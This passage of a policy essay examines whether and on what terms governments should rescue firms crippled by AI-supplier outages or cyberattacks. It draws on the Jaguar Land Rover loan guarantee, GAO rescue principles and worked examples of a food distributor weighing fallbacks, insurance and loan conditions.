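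Sacks's reply also assumes that the other suppliers are healthy. If one supplier fails because investors have stopped believing in AI companies generally, its rivals may be short of money at the same time. The House resolution mainly concerns this kind of crash, which is also when a failed supplier would be hardest to sell.

### Who pays for the harm a supplier causes?

Lawsuits could also bankrupt a supplier. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times that amount, from its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A company with a captive has to set money aside, but it still bears the loss unless the captive buys reinsurance.

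A supplier faces much less risk from its own customers' claims, because standard contracts cap them at a year's fees. If an outage cost each of the 2,000 distributors £1 million, the supplier would owe them at most £48,000 each, a total of £96 million against losses of £2 billion. The cap makes an outage less likely to bankrupt the supplier. It also leaves the supplier with less than 5 percent of the loss, so its main reason to prevent outages is the fear of losing customers, and that fear is weak if customers cannot leave quickly.

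CSIS reports that even large firms often accept these caps because there are so few leading suppliers. The main exception is copyright, where several suppliers promise to cover claims against their customers. Small firms have the least bargaining power and the least money to absorb a loss. If the supplier is already bankrupt, even the distributor's £48,000 claim ranks behind those of the secured lenders, and any payment would probably arrive long after the distributor had run out of cash.

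## When should a government step in, and on what terms?

A distributor that has lost its AI model can recover very little from the supplier and may have no insurance for the stoppage, so the government may be its last source of help. The usual argument for helping is that the stoppage hurts suppliers and workers who could not protect themselves, private lenders will not lend in time, the firm is viable, and help costs the public less than a collapse. The state guarantee for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) is the best case for testing these four premises, because ministers, MPs and security experts have argued about it in public ever since.

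### Could the suppliers and workers have protected themselves?

JLR's suppliers had no way to check its computer security, and its workers could not spread their jobs over several employers. Many suppliers also had to give JLR credit, since it normally pays 60 days after an invoice. In the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *The Work of the Department for Business and Trade* (2025), Matt Western MP described a typical family firm with perhaps 100 staff and sales of £15 million, where neither the owners nor their lenders would want a loan secured on the owners' homes.

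Still, a supplier has some choice about how much it depends on one customer. If it expects the state to step in when that customer stops buying, it has less reason to keep cash or look for a second customer. But a firm whose machines make sunroofs for one Range Rover model may need a long time to win another carmaker's business, and its employees have no say in how much it depends on one customer.

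Peter Kyle, the business secretary who approved the guarantee, also told MPs that some of JLR's suppliers sell a fifth or a quarter of their output to other carmakers and could not stay open on those sales alone. He concluded that other car companies would have gone under too. That is probably an exaggeration, because a carmaker that cannot replace a part has a strong reason to lend money to the firm that makes it.

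The food distributor's suppliers are in less danger. A farm that sells it lettuce can sell to another wholesaler the same day, unless a shared AI failure has stopped 1,000 wholesalers at once. For firms like the distributor, the first premise holds only when many of them stop operating at once.

### Would private lenders have stepped in?

JLR had a £2 billion bank loan before ministers acted and left the government-guaranteed loan undrawn, although the banks may have been counting on state support. It is more plausible that the small suppliers could not borrow without a guarantee, but none of the guaranteed money went to them.

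The government could sensibly make some loans that a bank would refuse, because it can absorb the losses if thousands of loans go bad together and has a reason to care about people other than the borrower. But it could predict the length of an AI outage no better than a bank could, and it should expect to lose money on these loans.

### If the firm is viable, why won't its owner pay?

UK Export Finance had judged the risk of lending to JLR acceptable, but Alison Griffiths MP asked Kyle why the burden should not fall on JLR's parent company, Tata, which has "very deep pockets". The committee had already asked in a letter of 1 October what Tata would contribute (Business and Trade Committee, 2025). Kyle answered that JLR was bearing its losses and would have to repay anything it borrowed. He was right, but he did not explain why the state should back JLR's borrowing before Tata did.

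An owner usually knows a firm better than any official does. An owner that will not lend to its firm may doubt the firm's future, or may be waiting for the state to step in. A government could find out which by requiring the owner to put in, say, £1 for every £4 of guaranteed loan. Tata could easily meet such a rule. The distributor's owners might already have put everything they have into the business, so their failure to contribute more would not show that they doubted its future.

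The distributor's viability is also uncertain because it depends on how long the outage lasts, and the government would have to decide in week three.

### Does a rescue cost less than a collapse?

In a letter that Beyond the Vote summarises, Kyle told MPs that the economic cost of letting JLR's supply chain collapse "would far exceed the risk of this guarantee". He was probably right, but whether the guarantee was worthwhile also depends on how much it reduced the chance of a collapse.

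Suppose a collapse would have cost other people £3 billion, and the fee JLR pays covers the state's expected loss. The guarantee was then worth £300 million if it cut the chance of collapse by 10 percentage points, or £30 million if it cut the chance by 1 point. JLR has had at least £4.4 billion of cash and other credit at every reporting date since, which suggests the smaller figure is closer.

The cost of weaker precautions at other firms reduces this benefit. In the earlier example, the public lost a net £1 million a year when the parcel company cancelled its backup because it expected a rescue. If the JLR guarantee led 30 such firms to do the same, the losses would cancel out a £30 million benefit in one year and a £300 million benefit in ten.

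The government has not published a calculation like this. When an MP asked what assessment the Treasury had made of the value for money of such support, James Murray, the chief secretary to the Treasury, replied in April 2026 with the number of jobs at JLR and its suppliers. He added that the government "sets a high bar".

### Who objected to the guarantee?

Jamie MacColl, a cyber security researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, warned on the day of the announcement that companies might decide they did not need cyber insurance or better security (Financial Times, *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR*, 2025). Nine days later, he said that a repeat would be unusual, because JLR's suppliers employ voters in so many parliamentary constituencies (Bloomberg, *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime*, 2025). If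 he is right on both points, the guarantee mainly weakens precautions at the few firms with similar political weight.

Kyle said he "fundamentally" disagreed with the charge of moral hazard. He told MPs that the loan was "not free money" and that any executive who thought it freed them from responsibility was badly mistaken. JLR's very large loss supports his argument. But American banks took more risk after the government approved them for money they never drew, so a promise of support can change a firm's behaviour even if the support costs its owners something.

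Ciaran Martin, who chairs the technical committee of the Cyber Monitoring Centre but was speaking personally, called the guarantee "an unfortunate precedent" because the government had acted without clear criteria, according to CSO Online's *Are nations ready to be the cybersecurity insurers of last resort?* (2026). He accepted that most reasonable people would expect the state to do something in some cases, but he wanted a framework agreed beforehand. That might mean compulsory insurance, tax breaks for buying insurance, or published principles for when the state steps in. Without a framework, he expected "a series of ad hoc precedents that will leave nobody any the wiser", according to TechRadar's *It would be better to have a framework*.

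The security researcher Kevin Beaumont feared that the guarantee would attract criminals. "If I was an e-crime threat actor, I'd zero in on the UK," he says in SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack on JLR Prompts £1.5 Billion UK Government Intervention*. Criminals might expect a firm with public backing to have more money for a ransom, but a firm that can pay its wages for another month is under less pressure to pay one. Attack numbers will not show which effect is stronger, because they were already rising. RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy* reports that "highly significant" incidents rose by 50 percent in 2025. Beaumont's worry does not apply to ordinary faults at an AI supplier, because they are not deliberate attacks.

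The Business and Trade Committee welcomed the guarantee but could not see how the government chose whom to help. In its *Letter to the Secretary of State relating to answers given* (2025), it asked why ministers had supported JLR and British Steel but refused ExxonMobil's ethylene plant in Fife, and mentioned the Lindsey oil refinery as a contrasting case. Kyle had told the committee that he had "no algorithm or equation" and used his judgment after considering the number of employees, the effect on the region, and national security and resilience.

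In April 2026 another MP asked whether the government would set up a formal framework. McDonald, the junior business minister, replied that the government assessed requests "on a case-by-case basis" when a disruption was "acute and exogenous", meaning sudden and from outside. An AI supplier's outage fits this description better than many cyberattacks, because a firm's own weak defences may have let attackers in.

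### Published rules or deliberate vagueness?

A government may refuse to say which firms it would rescue, in the hope that firms will prepare for the worst. This also leaves it free to respond to events that no rule covers. But vagueness works only if firms think help is unlikely, and the firms most likely to expect a rescue are large employers with many suppliers, whose failure would do the most damage. MPs argue that the vagueness also leaves industry uncertain, Rowe reports in *Call for Economic Security Minister*.

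The parcel company, with its £2 million backup, shows what a rule could add. If the company expected the government to help after half of all stoppages and to cover 80 percent of the loss, it would pay an average of £3.2 million a year with the backup and £3 million without it, so it would cancel the backup.

Now suppose the government publishes a rule that firms without a tested backup get no help, but ministers break the rule half the time. If a company went without a backup, it could expect help after only a quarter of stoppages, which would raise its average yearly cost to £4 million. The company therefore keeps its backup. So a rule can do some good even if everybody knows ministers will sometimes break it.

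Published rules also have drawbacks, since firms may do the minimum required and then treat help as a right. A government could avoid this by publishing only what disqualifies a firm, without promising to help the rest. Firms would then know that they needed a backup but could not count on rescue even if they had one.

British officials can insist on a written direction from the minister before breaking a spending rule, which makes breaking one awkward. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, argued in a Commons statement in February 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the need for directions over British Steel and JLR showed that the Treasury's spending rules were unsuitable. The government declined to change them, according to his committee's *Toward a new doctrine for economic security* (2026). Byrne may be right that the rules give too little weight to resilience,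 but without the direction the public would probably not have learned that the JLR guarantee went beyond the agency's normal limits.

### The Government Accountability Office's principles

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has written the most systematic set of principles for helping private companies. GAO's *Financial Assistance* (2010) reviewed the American rescues that followed the 2008 financial crisis, in which eight companies received more than $447 billion. It lists eight principles:

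- Identify the problem, and separate what needs an immediate response from what will take longer.
- Decide what the national interest is and set clear goals.
- Protect the government's interests, for example through collateral, payment for risk, controls over management and concessions from everyone involved.
- Coordinate with other governments if the crisis is international.
- Plan for conflicts between the government's roles as owner, lender and regulator.
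- Explain the help to Congress and taxpayers.
- Set up monitoring and other controls to check how the money is used.
- Limit moral hazard by making help a last resort and saying when it will end.

The GAO also wants the requirements to be strict enough that companies would rather not ask for help. The requirements were often severe in the 2008 rescues. Of the 92 directors who sat on the eight companies' boards in 2010, 73 had joined since November 2008, and the government had chosen 38.

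The JLR guarantee satisfies some of the principles. Kyle cited the national interest, JLR pays for the risk, the banks carry a fifth of it, and the loan has a fixed term. The guarantee does less well as a last resort, since JLR had just borrowed from banks without it. It also does badly on monitoring, since Kyle says in the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Secretary of State* (2026) that the government cannot directly track JLR's second- and third-tier suppliers, the firms that sell to JLR's own suppliers.

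GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) later applied the agency's principles to insurance against catastrophic cyberattacks. It recommends that any federal scheme have clear criteria for cover, specific security requirements and its own funding, with concessions from all market participants. Naamane told Congress in 2025 that without security requirements, some policyholders could rely on federal help and neglect their defences. For AI failures, the natural equivalent would be to require firms to have a tested way of working without the model.

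### What became of the "cyber state of distress"?

The United States has tried to define in advance which cyber incidents justify federal help. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to rethink cyber policy, proposed a "cyber state of distress" that would unlock federal aid, much as a disaster declaration does after a hurricane. Congress enacted part of the proposal in 2021 by creating the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund.

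Nobody had used the fund by November 2025, according to Leiserson's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (2025). He says this is partly because the criteria for declaring a significant incident are hard to assess. Officials have to judge whether "otherwise available resources" are enough to deal with the incident, and they may not know in the first days.

The fund would not have saved the distributor anyway. The U.S. Code's *Cyber Response and Recovery Fund* lists technical help, such as analysing malware and protecting networks, and grants for equipment, software and contract staff. It does not list wages, rent or loans. Recipients must report how they used the money, a condition Britain did not publicly attach to the JLR guarantee.

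Leiserson suggests using independent severity ratings to decide when aid becomes available. The Cyber Monitoring Centre rates incidents by their cost to the economy and the number of people affected. It put the attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in category 2 and the JLR attack in category 3. A government could, for instance, announce that it would consider loan guarantees for incidents in category 3 or above.

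This trigger would be clearer than the American one, and ministers could not easily manipulate it. But the centre aims to publish its rating within 30 days, and the distributor runs out of cash in 21. Counting the days an AI service has been down, as suggested earlier for insurance, would be quicker. A rating also covers the whole event, so the government would still have to decide which affected firms to help.

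### Fees and losses for the owners

Charging well-prepared firms a lower fee does little to encourage preparation if the loan is small. Suppose a guarantee costs 2 percent of the loan a year for a firm with a tested fallback and 6 percent for a firm without one. If the distributor has a 5 percent chance each year of needing £300,000 for a year, having a tested fallback would save it an average of £600 a year in fees. With the same odds and a £1.5 billion loan, the average saving would be £3 million a year, enough to matter to a large company.

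Taking part of the company gives its owners a stronger incentive. After a five-week outage, the distributor would earn £10,000 a week and be worth about £5 million. If the state took a tenth of the shares in return for its help, the owners would lose about £500,000. If the chance of this is 5 percent a year, the average loss is £25,000 a year, about forty times the difference in fees.

Harsh terms can also make owners ask for help too late. A family that fears giving up a tenth of its firm may wait until the fourth week of a crisis, when wages are unpaid and suppliers have stopped delivering. Some owners would rather close than share control, and their employees would then lose their jobs. The government could reduce this problem by taking a smaller stake in firms that apply early.

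### A safety standard, insurance and disclosure

The government could also limit help to firms that met a safety standard before the incident. Britain has a simple one for cyberattacks, Cyber Essentials. McDonald said in April that certification cut the likelihood of an insurance claim by 92 percent, although firms that choose to get certified are probably more careful to begin with. The certificate shows that a firm defends itself against common attacks, but a standard for AI-dependent firms would also have to test whether they could take orders by telephone if their AI supplier failed.

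RUSI's researchers doubt that voluntary standards are enough. They conclude that years of guidance have not meaningfully reduced the harm from cyber risk, and they want the law to make boards accountable for that risk. Conditions on rescues would not influence firms that never expect to need rescuing.

A government could also require firms to show that they had looked for insurance, so that they could not treat state support as a free substitute for a policy. It could accept either a policy or written refusals from two insurers, because requiring a policy would be unfair to firms that no insurer would cover against a shared supplier's failure. These records would also provide the missing figures on how many firms want such cover and cannot get it. But firms could collect refusals by asking for unreasonably generous cover, so the state would have to specify how much cover, and at what price,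 a firm should accept.

In the Financial Times' *Why — and how — is the UK government helping Jaguar Land Rover?* (2025), MacColl suggested that JLR and Tata should also have to guarantee openness about the attack, so that taxpayers could be confident the company had not been negligent and other businesses could learn from what happened. Managers who expect to explain a failure in public have a personal reason to prevent it. A loan condition could also require written reports even if lawyers discourage them.

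An investigation may take months, but the firm needs the money in days. The state could therefore lend first and raise the interest rate later if the investigation found that managers had ignored a known danger. JLR could afford the higher rate, but a large increase might bankrupt the distributor.

### Money for suppliers, and repayment

Kyle said he had required JLR to support its suppliers in return for the guarantee, and that JLR had committed to its early-payment scheme. He believed that 56 or 57 companies, all direct suppliers, had used the scheme by 11 November 2025. He could not say how many firms further down the supply chain had benefited. He later resisted reserving part of a guaranteed loan for suppliers, arguing that this would make the product less attractive to exporters.

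Reserving loan money for suppliers would also be easy to evade. JLR had £3 billion in cash, so it could have paid suppliers from the loan and spent the cash it saved on something else. A better condition would require the firm to pay every invoice within ten days while the guarantee is in force, and to demand the same of its direct suppliers. Officials could then check payment dates instead of tracing the loan.

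The effect of requiring repayment depends on how long the firm has to repay. After a six-week outage, the distributor would need £450,000 and would earn only £2,000 a week. At 7 percent interest, repayment would take slightly more than five years, so a five-year limit would exclude the distributor. A longer limit would save more firms but leave them with large debts and hardly any profit, and the next outage would probably close them.

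### Helping workers and suppliers directly

The committee asked twice in October 2025 why the government had not sent money straight to the suppliers. Its letter of 31 October suggested using the state-owned British Business Bank (Business and Trade Committee, 2025). Kyle replied that guaranteeing JLR's loan was quicker, as Beyond the Vote summarises. Direct payment was also difficult because the attack had taken down JLR's supply chain records, so JLR could not give the government a list of suppliers. A distributor that loses only its AI model would still have that list.

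Another idea was for the state to buy car parts directly from JLR's suppliers. West Midlands News' *JLR's bailout exposes a bigger problem* calls this "bizarre". The plan's one advantage was that a firm with an order for sunroofs would have bought glass and steel, so money would have reached the firms furthest down the supply chain. But the state would have had to store parts that only JLR could use and guess which ones the company would want. The plan would not work for fresh food, which would rot.

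Workers are easier to reach with aid, but subsidising their wages also helps the firm. Suppose £100,000 of the distributor's £150,000 weekly costs is wages, and the state pays 80 percent of them during an outage. The firm then loses £70,000 a week, and its £450,000 lasts more than six weeks instead of three. It survives a five-week outage without borrowing, but the state spends £400,000 that it will not get back. A firm that expected this would have less reason to pay for a fallback.

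Paying workers directly instead of rescuing their employer avoids moral hazard. When a British employer becomes insolvent, the state already pays redundancy money and some unpaid wages, up to legal limits. Making those payments faster and more generous after a large AI failure would protect staff whether or not the firm survived, and would give the owners nothing. However, it would not preserve the business, and redundancy payments do not replace the value lost when a viable firm closes.

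### Two distributors in the same outage

Suppose an outage cuts off the AI models of two distributors with the same costs and £450,000 each in the bank. The first tests its fallback every few months and can keep half its trade going by telephone. The second stops completely, despite two warnings from its auditors that it cannot work without its model. The second loses 4 percent of its customers each week, while the first loses only 2 percent because it is still delivering to some of them.

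| Length of outage | Firm with a tested fallback | Firm that ignored its auditors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | Needs no loan and has £200,000 left | Needs £300,000 and can repay it in 30 weeks |
| 8 weeks | Needs no loan and has £50,000 left | Needs £750,000 and can never repay it |
| 11 weeks | Needs £100,000 and can repay it in about 17 weeks | Needs £1.2 million and can never repay it |

After a five-week outage, only the careless firm, which has no fallback, needs help. A loan can save it only if the outage lasts between four and six weeks. The careful firm, which has a fallback, runs out of cash after nine weeks and can use a loan if the outage lasts between ten and twelve. A scheme that opens in week four would therefore lend mostly to firms without fallbacks, and one that opens in week ten would lend only to firms with them. Like a retention in an insurance policy, waiting makes firms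 bear the first losses themselves, and it rewards preparation without requiring the government to inspect firms.

To see how the conditions apply to the two firms, suppose the first applies for government support after 11 weeks and the second after five. Suppose also that two insurers had refused to cover the first firm against its AI supplier's failure, and that the second had never asked for cover.

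| Condition | Firm with a tested fallback | Firm that ignored its auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | The lower rate | The higher rate |
| Losses for owners | None, or a small stake | A larger stake, and perhaps a new chief executive |
| Safety standard | Met | Not met |
| Insurance sought | Yes, with two refusals | No |
| Disclosure | Little to hide | The auditors' warnings become public |
| Suppliers | Prompt payment of invoices | Prompt payment of invoices |
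| Repayment | About 17 weeks | About 30 weeks |

The first firm meets every condition. The second fails the safety standard and the insurance test, yet it is viable and would probably repay its 30-week loan. If the government refuses to lend, drivers who never saw the auditors' letters lose their jobs. If it agrees, it helps a firm that went without the years of testing its rival paid for. The first firm, which has customers and working procedures, could use a guaranteed loan to buy the second, keep most of its staff and leave the old owners with little. A sale like this could settle some cases, but the first firm could not buy 1,000 stopped distributors.

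### Cases the conditions do not settle

A firm may prepare sensibly and still fail the test. Suppose a distributor pays for a second AI supplier, switches to it successfully every few months, and then loses both suppliers because they rent the same data centre. The backup was not independent, but the distributor could hardly have known. Refusing help would punish the firm for what its suppliers did not disclose, but if the government accepted this excuse, firms would have no reason to ask where their suppliers' computers are.

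The conditions also barely cover what happens when a supplier closes for good. The careful distributor can survive on half its trade for nine weeks, but if it needs six months to adapt to a new model, a bridging loan only adds to its debts. It then has the weaker case for a loan, even though it did everything the government asked.

Conditions on public support are hard to enforce when a firm is essential. If a water company has ignored its auditors, the government would have to refuse support under those conditions, but everybody knows that the government will keep the water running.

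It is hard to say what counts as ignoring a warning. Most large firms have unresolved audit findings, some of them trivial. If ignoring a warning disqualified a firm from public help, managers would have a reason to commission fewer audits or ask for gentler ones. A firm that had never audited its systems might then have the cleanest record after an outage.
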